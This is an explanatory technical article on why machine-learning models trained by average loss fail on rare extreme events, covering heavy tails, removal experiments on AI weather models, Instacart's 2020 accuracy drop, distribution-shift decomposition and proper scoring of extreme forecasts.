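# Why models trained on normal conditions fail in rare extreme events, and what the remedies guarantee

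## Rare events and why average accuracy hides them

Machine-learning models predict things such as tomorrow's temperature, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or what the car ahead will do next. Developers fit these models to past examples and usually judge them by their accuracy over many cases, most of them ordinary. A model can score very well on this measure and still fail in a record heatwave, a city-wide blackout or a pandemic, when errors do the most harm. These are tail events, which lie in the rare, extreme part of a distribution, where a model has few or no training examples. Weather forecasters, insurers and builders of self-driving cars all face this problem, and their remedies range from collecting more extreme examples to changing the quantity that training minimizes.

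### Loss, training distribution and support

A loss measures how wrong a model is on one case. For a temperature forecast, it might be the squared difference between the forecast and the measured temperature, so an error of one degree gives a loss of 1 and an error of ten degrees gives a loss of 100. For a model that sorts payments into honest and fraudulent, it might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

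The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples were drawn from. Developers see only the sample, not the distribution itself. The distribution's support is the set of cases that have a nonzero probability under it. Driving logs from a city without snow come from a distribution whose support contains no snowy streets, and ten more years of logging there would not add any.

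Most training is average-loss training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization: it selects the model with the lowest mean loss on the training data. Write $z_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ examples (an input together with its outcome), $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ for the loss on that example. The mean loss is

$$\bar{\ell}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

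and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes it smallest. Every example carries the same weight, $1/n$, whether it records a mild Tuesday or the worst storm of the century. A kind of case therefore counts in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its loss.

### What a rare event adds to the mean

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on ordinary cases and a loss of 100 on extreme events, which make up one case in 10,000. Over 10,000 cases, the losses sum to 9,999 + 100 = 10,099, and the mean is 1.0099. If the loss on the extreme event had also been 1, the mean would have been 1, so a loss 100 times larger than usual raises the mean by only about 1%.

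Suppose a second model handles the extreme event well, with a loss of 1, but does slightly worse on everything else, with a loss of 1.02. Its mean loss is 1.02. Training on average loss favors the first model, as would any ranking by average score. That preference can be wrong because the loss seldom captures all the harm an error does. It usually measures the prediction error, in degrees or wrong labels, while the harm depends on what people did in reliance on the prediction. A developer can build the actual harm into the loss if someone can quantify it and the data contain enough extreme cases for the change to affect training.

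Testing has the same weakness, and a random test set may also contain no rare events at all. A test set of 1,000 cases has a 90% probability of containing no instance of a 1-in-10,000 event. Even with 10,000 cases, the probability is 37%. When the event is missing, the fragile model scores higher because the test doesn't include the cases where it fails.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies that compared models trained on past weather with physical models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere. The trained models now match or beat the physical ones on most headline scores. But those scores are averages over the whole globe and every available day, and the physical models generally still do better on record-breaking events. The reviewers attribute this partly to the training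 objective, because minimizing mean error rewards overall skill more than skill on rare events.

Average accuracy can also hide failures that are not catastrophic. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point to speech recognizers that did poorly on minority accents while their average performance looked strong. They propose worst-fraction training, which chooses the model with the lowest loss on its own hardest cases. This method draws on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction of cases, and distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains against the worst distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution.

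Rarity also makes the training signal noisy. A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the computer uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust $\theta$. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a task in which only the rare, critical cases carry useful information. The gradients from ordinary cases average out to zero, so those cases add only noise. If critical cases make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the usual estimate has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of an estimate that ignores the ordinary cases. With one critical case in a million, that is a factor of at least a million. The result assumes that gradients are about as large on critical cases as on ordinary ones, which Liu and Feng think plausible mainly early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Later in training,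 the bound may be too pessimistic. This problem is separate from the 1% in the mean, because even a developer who cares a great deal about the rare event gets a poor estimate of how to improve on it.

### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution, the part far from typical values, determines how large the worst events can be. The bell curve has a thin tail. The chance of exceeding the mean by more than three standard deviations is 0.00135, and the chance of exceeding it by more than six is about one in a billion. In a heavy tail, the probabilities fall much more slowly. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$, called the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the chance of exceeding $2x$ is 42% of the chance of exceeding $x$, however large $x$ is.

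*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) compares height with wealth. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.1 meters, the most likely split is 2.05 meters each, but if two strangers' fortunes add up to $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. When a distribution has heavy tails, a bad total usually comes from one enormous event rather than a run of moderately bad ones.

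To find out which kind of tail they face, analysts commonly fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values above some high threshold. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) explains that a positive shape parameter means a heavy tail, while a negative one means that the values have an upper limit. For a power law, the shape parameter is $1/\alpha$. The parameter is hard to estimate because there are few extremes on record.

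No sample reaches beyond its own maximum, so past data always leave out some of the tail. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, works out how much. The chance that the next observation exceeds all $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the largest. That is true of thin and heavy tails alike. What differs is the margin by which the new record beats the old. For a power law with $\alpha$ above 1, the share of the true mean that lies above the largest value yet seen is, on average and for large samples,

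$$\Gamma\!\left(2 - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) n^{\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, here a factor between 0.88 and 1. With $\alpha = 1.25$ and 1,000 observations the formula gives about 23%. A million observations still leave about 6% out of sight. For a bell curve the part of the mean beyond the maximum of 1,000 observations is about 0.003 standard deviations, which is negligible next to ordinary sampling error. Taleb also found by simulation that with $\alpha = 1.25$ and 1,000 observations the sample mean falls below the true mean about 80% of the time.

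This qualifies the 1% calculation, which assumed that the loss on the extreme event had a fixed and known size. If the losses have a heavy tail, extreme cases may make up a large part of the true mean loss, and a developer who computes the mean from the available cases will usually underestimate it. The $1/(n+1)$ rule also assumes that the draws come independently from one unchanging distribution. The climate doesn't meet this condition. Messori and colleagues note that a warming climate breaks records much more often than a stationary one would.

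### Black swans and gray swans

Europeans thought all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) uses the name "black swan" for events with three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to their possibility, their impact is extreme, and people afterwards construct explanations that make them look predictable. The third attribute matters when repairing a model after a failure, because people tend to choose a narrow fix in hindsight. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, which France built along the route of the previous German invasion and which the Germans went around in the next one.

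A heavy tail describes how large events get, whereas a black swan is an event that somebody failed to foresee. Taleb holds that heavy tails only make black swans worse, and that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. For example, a turkey's slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher.

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026), which uses a weather model to turn ordinary hurricanes into worse ones, defines gray swans as "plausible but unobserved extreme events". Taleb uses the term slightly differently, for events that are rare and consequential but consistent with the assumed statistics. In his usage, a gray swan to someone who assumes a power law is a black swan to someone who assumes a bell curve.

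The position paper *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (Jin and Lee, 2025) uses "black swan" for catastrophes that fall outside a system's current model and to which it assigns almost no probability, or whose harm it underestimates. The paper adds that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them. The practical test is whether anyone can describe the event in advance, because engineers can then simulate it and see what the model does. No scenario can target an event that nobody can describe, which leaves Taleb's advice to adjust to the existence of such events instead of trying to predict them.

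### Three situations

An extreme event can defeat a model in three ways, and the same remedy will not serve for all of them.

An extreme event may be rare but still present in the training data. For example, a few decades of weather records contain many days hotter than 99% of all days. A model can learn from these examples, but training on average loss gives them little weight because there are so few of them. Developers can partly correct this by weighting the rare examples more heavily.

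The event may instead be absent from the data. Extra weight then has no effect, because there are no examples to weight. Worst-fraction training has the same limit, since it selects its hard cases from those the training distribution covers. If the event is missing only because the sample is too small, as when a sample of 1,000 misses a 1-in-10,000 event, a larger sample can fix the problem. If the event lies outside the support, meaning the training distribution gives it zero probability, more data from the same source will not help. Someone then has to collect examples elsewhere, synthesize them, or build in knowledge such as the laws of physics. Whether an event is absent also depends on which records are used, since a flood without precedent in one country may closely resemble floods recorded in another.

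A rare event may also change the relation between inputs and outcomes. In 2008, researchers at Google found that searches about flu tracked the spread of the illness, and they built a model on that correlation. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes the failure to changes in how people searched, caused partly by Google's changes to its own product, though it is cautious because Google released few details. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CSET described the same problem in retail and fraud-detection models after shoppers abruptly changed their habits. In such cases the inputs may look familiar, and training on more examples of the old relation, real or synthetic, reinforces the model's error.

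Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, draw a closely related distinction and suggest remedies for each case. If familiar but difficult cases have become more common, they suggest reweighting the existing data. If the model rarely or never saw certain cases, they suggest collecting examples of them. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the remedy may be to label data from the new conditions or to add input variables that make the relation stable again.

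Real events can combine these situations. On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly one-third of San Francisco, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of the day. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they handled 7,000 dark signals during the outage. But taxis also froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars sometimes ask the company to confirm a choice at a dark signal, and it received more requests than it could handle, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The engineers had prepared for the rare event of a single dark signal, but scoring the cars one intersection at a time would not have revealed the load that thousands of dark signals at once put on the whole service.

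### The order of work

Anyone who has to make a model safe for extreme events, or judge a claim that it is safe, does best to start by diagnosing the cause of failure, because the cause determines which remedies could work. The next step is to score extreme cases separately from the average, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a later change helped. Stress tests then run the model on deliberately extreme scenarios, real or synthetic. For a gray swan, these tests are the only direct evidence, before the event itself, of how the model behaves. With suitable weighting, they can also be used to estimate how often the model will fail. Engineers then retrain the model with added extreme examples or a different objective. The last step is to guard the model in use by detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a safer fallback, since a black swan is by definition missing from every scenario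 the engineers thought to write.

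## Finding out why a model fails on an extreme event

A model may fail on an extreme event because similar events were rare in the training data, because they were absent from it, or because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Engineers can't tell which from the size of the error. A wrong diagnosis can waste months, because collecting or simulating examples of an absent event can take that long. Some remedies also conflict. Engineers who believe that the relation has changed usually discard old data, which contain the records of past extremes.

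Three checks help to tell the causes apart:

1. Search the training data for cases that resemble the event. Engineers can do this before the event happens, as long as they can describe it.
2. Remove the similar cases, retrain the model and compare its forecasts. This shows whether the model depends on those cases.
3. Once the event has produced outcomes, split the loss of accuracy into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

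### Searching for similar cases

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Rainfall peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometer square around the city, according to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the leading AI weather models train on. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm. Yet GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

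*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two ways a model could predict a storm stronger than any in its training data for the same place. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker storms there and extends the pattern. In translocation, it learns from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong. The researchers searched ERA5 between 20 and 50 degrees north for storms of the same type as the Dubai storm, extratropical cyclones, in which warm and cold air masses meet. Many had brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Storms this wet were absent from the local data but only rare in the global data, so searching only that region would have given the wrong diagnosis.

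A search also has to look at inputs in combination. Around Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity were both high, but neither was unprecedented. Together they carried more moisture northward than in any local training case. An engineer who only compared each input with its own historical range would have missed this.

Having similar cases in the training data doesn't guarantee a good forecast, either. The team examined the five wettest extratropical cyclones of 2020 to 2023, which brought roughly 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data contained stronger storms of the same type. The underestimate is probably due in part to the familiar difficulty of learning from rare examples.

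Another part of the failure has nothing to do with rarity. FuXi, another AI weather model, forecast 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead, which is less than the local training maximum. The event was just as rare in the training data at either range, so rarity doesn't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the five-day shortfall to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, a tendency known as spectral bias, and the usual training loss makes it worse. If a model forecasts a narrow band of heavy rain slightly out of place, the loss counts the error twice, once where the rain fell and once where the model put it, so a blurred forecast scores better. More examples of extreme rain wouldn't change that, so the remedy is a loss that rewards fine detail or a different kind of model. Comparing short-range with long-range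 forecasts of the same event is an easy way to avoid mistaking smoothing for an inability to go beyond the local training data.

### Removing events and retraining

A search can show that two storms look alike, but not whether a model can use one to forecast the other. To test this, engineers can remove the similar storms from the training data, retrain the model, and measure how much worse its forecasts get.

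Some of the same researchers did this for hurricanes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), using NVIDIA's FourCastNet. The model takes in 20 atmospheric variables across the globe, predicts their values six hours later, and uses those predictions as input for the next six-hour step. The team measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. In ERA5, a value below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or higher on the five-category hurricane scale, and the team counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

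| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of later Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A random quarter of the data, but no Category 3–5 storms | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong storms | All data with Category 3–5 storms in the tropics, also a quarter of the total | Storms stop strengthening at about 980 hPa |
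| No strong Pacific storms | Data with such storms in the western Pacific | Many Pacific storms fall well below 970 hPa |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Data with such storms in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms fall well below 970 hPa |

The team trained FourCastNet five times on each set, using different random starting values, so that the result would not depend on a single run. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days. The team then tested each model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, forecasting each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

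In 2023, Hurricane Lee's wind speed rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data, or on data with random removals, took Lee's pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When the training data contained no strong storms, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in *SIAM News* that none of these forecasts went below 980 hPa, while the pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa.

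The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began before the storm had reached 988 hPa, the limit of the training data, the models trained without strong storms tracked its intensification for about a day and then levelled off near that limit. If it began after the storm had passed the limit, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back toward pressures in their training data. None of their forecasts reached the true minimum. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. Anyone relying on such a forecast would have prepared for a moderate storm, with no sign that a catastrophic one was coming.

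The smaller data set can't be the cause of the failure, because the models with data removed at random also lost a quarter of it and did as well as the full version. The failure did not show up in the ordinary scores. The models trained without strong storms performed about as well as the others on global and tropical weather, on the storms' tracks, and on Category 1 and 2 storms.

The experiment also showed that searching the training data for storms with similar pressure isn't enough to find useful precedents. Even after the removal, the data contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 hurricane's, but they didn't help the model. In the tropics, wind speed rises steadily as pressure falls, while farther from the equator very low pressure often comes with light winds.

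Training on strong storms from other oceans helped. The models trained without strong Pacific storms forecast strengthening for all 13 Category 5 storms in the western Pacific, and did about as well as the full version on 3 of them. The models trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better on Atlantic storms than those trained on no strong storms at all. Both groups still did worse than the full version, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific accounts for about half of the strong storms in the data and the North Atlantic for only about 9%, so far more storms were removed in the Pacific case.

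Comparing versions can also show that a suspected cause is not the main one. In a real hurricane, the pressure difference that pulls air inward roughly balances the forces that push it outward. FourCastNet's forecasts violate this balance within about 200 kilometers of the center. But the full version violates it about as much as the failing versions do and still forecasts Category 5 storms fairly well, so the violation alone doesn't explain the failures. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples are the main cause, and that enforcing the balance might not improve forecasts of unprecedented storms.

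Removal experiments have their own weaknesses. This one tested one model and one kind of event. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but they say that models might be able to learn some other extremes from weaker examples. The researchers also hid known storms to learn how a model treats unknown ones, which assumes that the step from today's strongest storms to a worse one resembles the step from Category 2 to Category 5. Finally, the test evaluates newly trained models, and the one in service may have learned from different data or with different settings.

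The computation needed to retrain a model is another obstacle, so for the Dubai storm the team trained the finished GraphCast further on altered data instead of starting from scratch. In the altered data, no Dubai-type storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The team left the Dubai data unchanged. If GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms, the change should not have affected its forecast for Dubai. But that forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm, although GraphCast still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global scores hardly changed.

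This is good evidence that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if those other storms had been missing from the training data. The altered data still contained them, with false rainfall totals, so the extra training trained GraphCast to predict no more than 30 mm for such storms. A model trained without strong storms might or might not have done better than one trained on false totals.

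The University of Chicago group publicised this finding in October 2026 in an Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth article, *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events by Learning from Other Regions*. The last five words of the title are a condition that is easy to overlook. Messori and colleagues also say in their review that transfer may succeed when good analogues exist elsewhere. For events without precedent anywhere, the evidence is now mixed. The Chicago studies tested models that produce a single forecast from each starting condition. *Beyond the record* (2026), which evaluates AI models that forecast probabilities, reports findings that "challenge claims that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes". The cyclone result is therefore a reason to test a particular model, but it is not enough to judge all of them.

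If an event has good analogues elsewhere in the world, training on global data may be enough. A weather service that trained only on its own country's records would miss those analogues. If the event has no analogue anywhere, Sun and colleagues see promise in adding strong storms simulated with physical models to the training data.

### A changed relation: Instacart in spring 2020

The grocery delivery company Instacart sends workers called shoppers to stores to fill customers' orders. Its app uses a model to estimate whether the shopper will find each item on the shelf. According to VentureBeat, the model's inputs include the time, the day of the week and details of the item.

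Instacart's accuracy in predicting product availability began to fall in mid-March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic took hold in the United States, and dropped from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, Fortune). People who had bought toilet paper only occasionally were clearing it from the shelves, along with wipes, eggs and cheese.

Searching the training data for similar cases would have misled the engineers here. For a request for eggs at a certain store on a Tuesday evening, the search would have found many near-identical examples and suggested that the training data covered the case, but those examples came from a time when the eggs were usually in stock. Engineers can detect this kind of failure by comparing recent outcomes with the model's predictions on inputs that look ordinary. Instacart could do this quickly because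 its shoppers mark every item as found or not found. A lender, by contrast, may wait months or years to learn which borrowers default.

Instacart's engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, so the model would learn mostly from the new conditions. They updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours and adjusted the settings that control training. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%. Sharath Rao, the company's machine-learning director, described the shorter window as a tradeoff between how much data the model uses and how recent that data is.

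A model trained only on ten recent, quiet days has no example of an earlier crisis to draw on when the next one begins. Instacart later wrote that floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula caused smaller versions of the same problem, with spikes in orders canceled because items were out of stock. The company also found that its models responded slowly to abrupt shifts because they needed many new observations first. As a stopgap that required no retraining, staff could change the threshold of predicted availability at which the app offers an item.

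The drop from 93% to 61% probably had several causes, which a single accuracy figure cannot separate. Eggs became harder to find, so the relation between a request and its outcome changed. Customers also ordered different things, so items that were always hard to predict may have made up a larger share of the total. Instacart took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers, some of whom may have missed items that an experienced shopper would have found.

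### Splitting the loss of accuracy

The method of Cai and colleagues divides such a drop into parts. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution in the new conditions. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's mean loss on cases with inputs $x$ under $P$ and under $Q$. If the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, the two are equal.

The difficulty is that $R_P$ and $R_Q$ can only be compared on inputs that occur in both conditions. The researchers therefore define a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. With $p$ and $q$ for the densities of the inputs under $P$ and $Q$, the density of $S$ is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. The rise in mean loss then splits into

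$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] ={}& \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder mix}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean over the distribution in its subscript. The harder-mix part grows when the inputs common to both conditions are ones on which the model already did poorly. The changed-relation part compares losses on the same inputs before and after. The unfamiliar-inputs part measures how much worse the model does on inputs that are frequent in the new conditions but rare or missing in training.

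The method cannot sample from $S$ directly, so it reweights the existing samples. The analyst pools inputs from both conditions and trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that an input $x$ came from the new conditions. If the two samples are the same size, each training case gets a weight proportional to $\pi(x)$ and each new case a weight proportional to $1-\pi(x)$. Samples of different sizes require a correction to these weights. A training case whose input is easy to identify as old gets almost no weight, while one that could have come from either sample gets much more. The weighted mean losses on the training and new cases estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$ respectively, and subtraction gives the three parts.

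Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. They built the causes of failure into the data so that they could check the diagnosis and then test the matching remedy. The three middle columns give the percentage points of accuracy that each part accounts for.

| Training data and use | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Remedy | Accuracy before and after remedy |
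|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, used in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education as an input | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

The Maryland result shows how easily one can mistake a missing input for a changed relation. The researchers had withheld each person's education from the model. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people with the same inputs had different chances of being employed. Adding education to the West Virginia data was enough to restore the accuracy. An analyst who didn't know this might have concluded that the two states' job markets work differently and started an expensive survey in Maryland.

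In the last row, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy by 11 points, even though the largest part is unfamiliar inputs, which would suggest collecting new data. The researchers warn that the border between the harder-mix part and the unfamiliar-inputs part is somewhat arbitrary, so we can't use their relative size to decide whether to reweight or collect. We can decide by looking at the training data. The training set in the last row contained some older people but too few, while the one in the middle row contained none.

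The split also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained models to classify land use from satellite images taken before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onward. They described each image by the features the network computed from it. For a model trained to minimize average loss, unfamiliar inputs accounted for 4.62 points of lost accuracy, the harder mix for 2.82 and a changed relation for almost none. With a method that forces the features of old and new images to be similar, unfamiliar inputs accounted for only 1.49 points, but a changed relation accounted for 5.29. The total loss stayed at about seven points. The method had made the features of the new images resemble those of the old ones without making them reliable for predicting land use, so an engineer who checked only for unfamiliar inputs would have thought that it worked.

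Instacart's engineers could have applied the decomposition to orders from February and March 2020. Requests for the same kinds of items at the same stores in both months would form the shared distribution, and the rise in errors on those requests would measure the effect of the changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The engineers would have had to leave the date out of the inputs, because no date falls in both months and including it would leave no overlap.

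For many tail events, nothing in the training data resembles the event, so the shared distribution doesn't exist and the decomposition is invalid. Removal experiments and simulation are then the only ways to learn more before the next such event. The method also needs labeled outcomes from the event, so it can explain a failure only after the failure has begun. If there are few outcomes, its estimates are imprecise. In the Maryland test, the standard errors were between about 0.7 and 1 percentage point, so the harder-mix part of 0.78 was indistinguishable from zero. A week-long heatwave supplies far fewer independent cases than a census, so an analyst who splits its errors three ways may be interpreting noise.

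## Measuring performance on extremes without a misleading test

Comparing models' errors only on the cases that turned out extreme favors models that predict extremes too often, and it can rank an excellent forecast below a useless one. The test is an obvious choice for engineers who have changed a model to fix a failure, because the average score doesn't show whether the new version handles extremes better. In 2026, weather researchers disagreed over a prominent result that rested partly on such a test.

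### A physical model wins on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid squares. For each square and calendar month, they took the highest temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. Any higher value in 2020 counted as a heat record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighboring squares.

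Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it predicts), and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap, meaning that the models rarely forecast values far beyond the most extreme one in the training data for that place.

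Selecting cases by outcome can mislead, so the study included other tests. One measured how many of the forecast records came true and how many of the actual records the model had forecast. HRES had the better tradeoff between the two. Another selected cases by forecast, keeping only those where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily use had forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases.

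In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), KIT's Zhang advised against relying on AI alone for high-risk applications. However, in an earlier comparison, *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (2024), Olivetti and Messori found AI models competitive on extremes, with results that varied by region and lead time.

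All the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested produce a single forecast, not a set of probabilities. They predicted that probabilistic AI models would probably have similar trouble with record-breaking events, since those models are trained on the same ERA5 data. In a talk on May 7, 2026, they said their evaluation of such models was ongoing.

### Why a good forecast looks bad on extreme days

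Developers usually train single-forecast models to minimize squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on certain mornings the best available information implies a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 40°C. The mean is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31°C. On the days that turn out hot, this forecast is 9 degrees too low, while a forecaster who says 40°C every morning looks perfect.

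| Forecast issued every morning | Squared error on hot days | Mean squared error on all days |
|---|---|---|
| 31°C | 81 | 9 |
| 40°C | 0 | 90 |

The underprediction also tends to grow with the severity of the selected cases. *Beyond the record*, the evaluation of probabilistic AI models introduced earlier, proves that, for given information, raising the threshold for "extreme" can never shrink the average underprediction of an ideal mean forecast, because the forecast stays the same while the selected outcomes get higher. We would therefore expect a mean forecast's errors to grow with the record margin, whether or not the model has a cap.

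If the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. The paper cites the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. The public had received no warning, and a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists in 2015.

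Their simulation shows that scoring only the extreme outcomes can rank a much worse forecaster first. They drew 10,000 outcomes and compared a perfect forecaster, who knew the mean of the distribution behind each outcome, with an "extremist" who added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the perfect forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

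The same thing happens in business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop whose managers ask whether the demand forecast was good after strawberries sell out by midday. If they ask only on such days, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem to have underestimated demand. A forecaster who expects such reviews has a reason to exaggerate demand.

The dilemma explains the AI models' underprediction better than it explains HRES's lead. HRES produces one simulated course of the weather, not a mean. Suppose a simulation produced 30°C or 40°C at random, with the right probabilities. On hot days it would produce 30°C nine times out of ten, so on average it would be 9 degrees too low, just like the mean forecast. Its mean squared error on those days would be 90, compared with 81 for the mean forecast. To beat the AI models on hot days, HRES must use better information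 about the coming weather, forecast extremes more often, or benefit from the data used to score it. Later work found some evidence for each of these.

### Scoring probabilities

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to focus a test of single-number forecasts on extremes without creating the dilemma. They recommended asking for probabilities and judging them with a proper score. Suppose the outcome $Y$ follows the distribution $G$. A score $S$, where lower is better, is proper if no forecast $F$ can be expected to beat $G$ itself:

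$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)$$

This has to be true whatever $G$ is. A forecaster then has nothing to gain, on average, by reporting anything but the true probabilities.

For a yes-or-no event, the standard proper score is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the temperature example, a forecaster who gives 40°C a probability of $p$ has an expected score of $0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9p^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.1$, the true probability. Scoring only the hot days changes the expected score to $(1-p)^2$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. A proper score is therefore no longer proper when the cases are selected by outcome.

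The Brier score doesn't measure how far beyond a threshold the outcome went. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score does:

$$\int_t^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

In this formula, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, $y$ is the actual outcome, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every level above the threshold $t$. Integrating over all values instead gives the ordinary continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

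With $t$ = 35°C, the honest forecast of 90% for 30°C and 10% for 40°C has an expected score of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for forecasting 31°C with certainty and 4.5 for forecasting 40°C with certainty. The honest forecast receives a small penalty on cool days, for the probability it gave to 40°C, and a larger one on hot days. The score stays proper because the evaluator sets the threshold in advance and counts every day.

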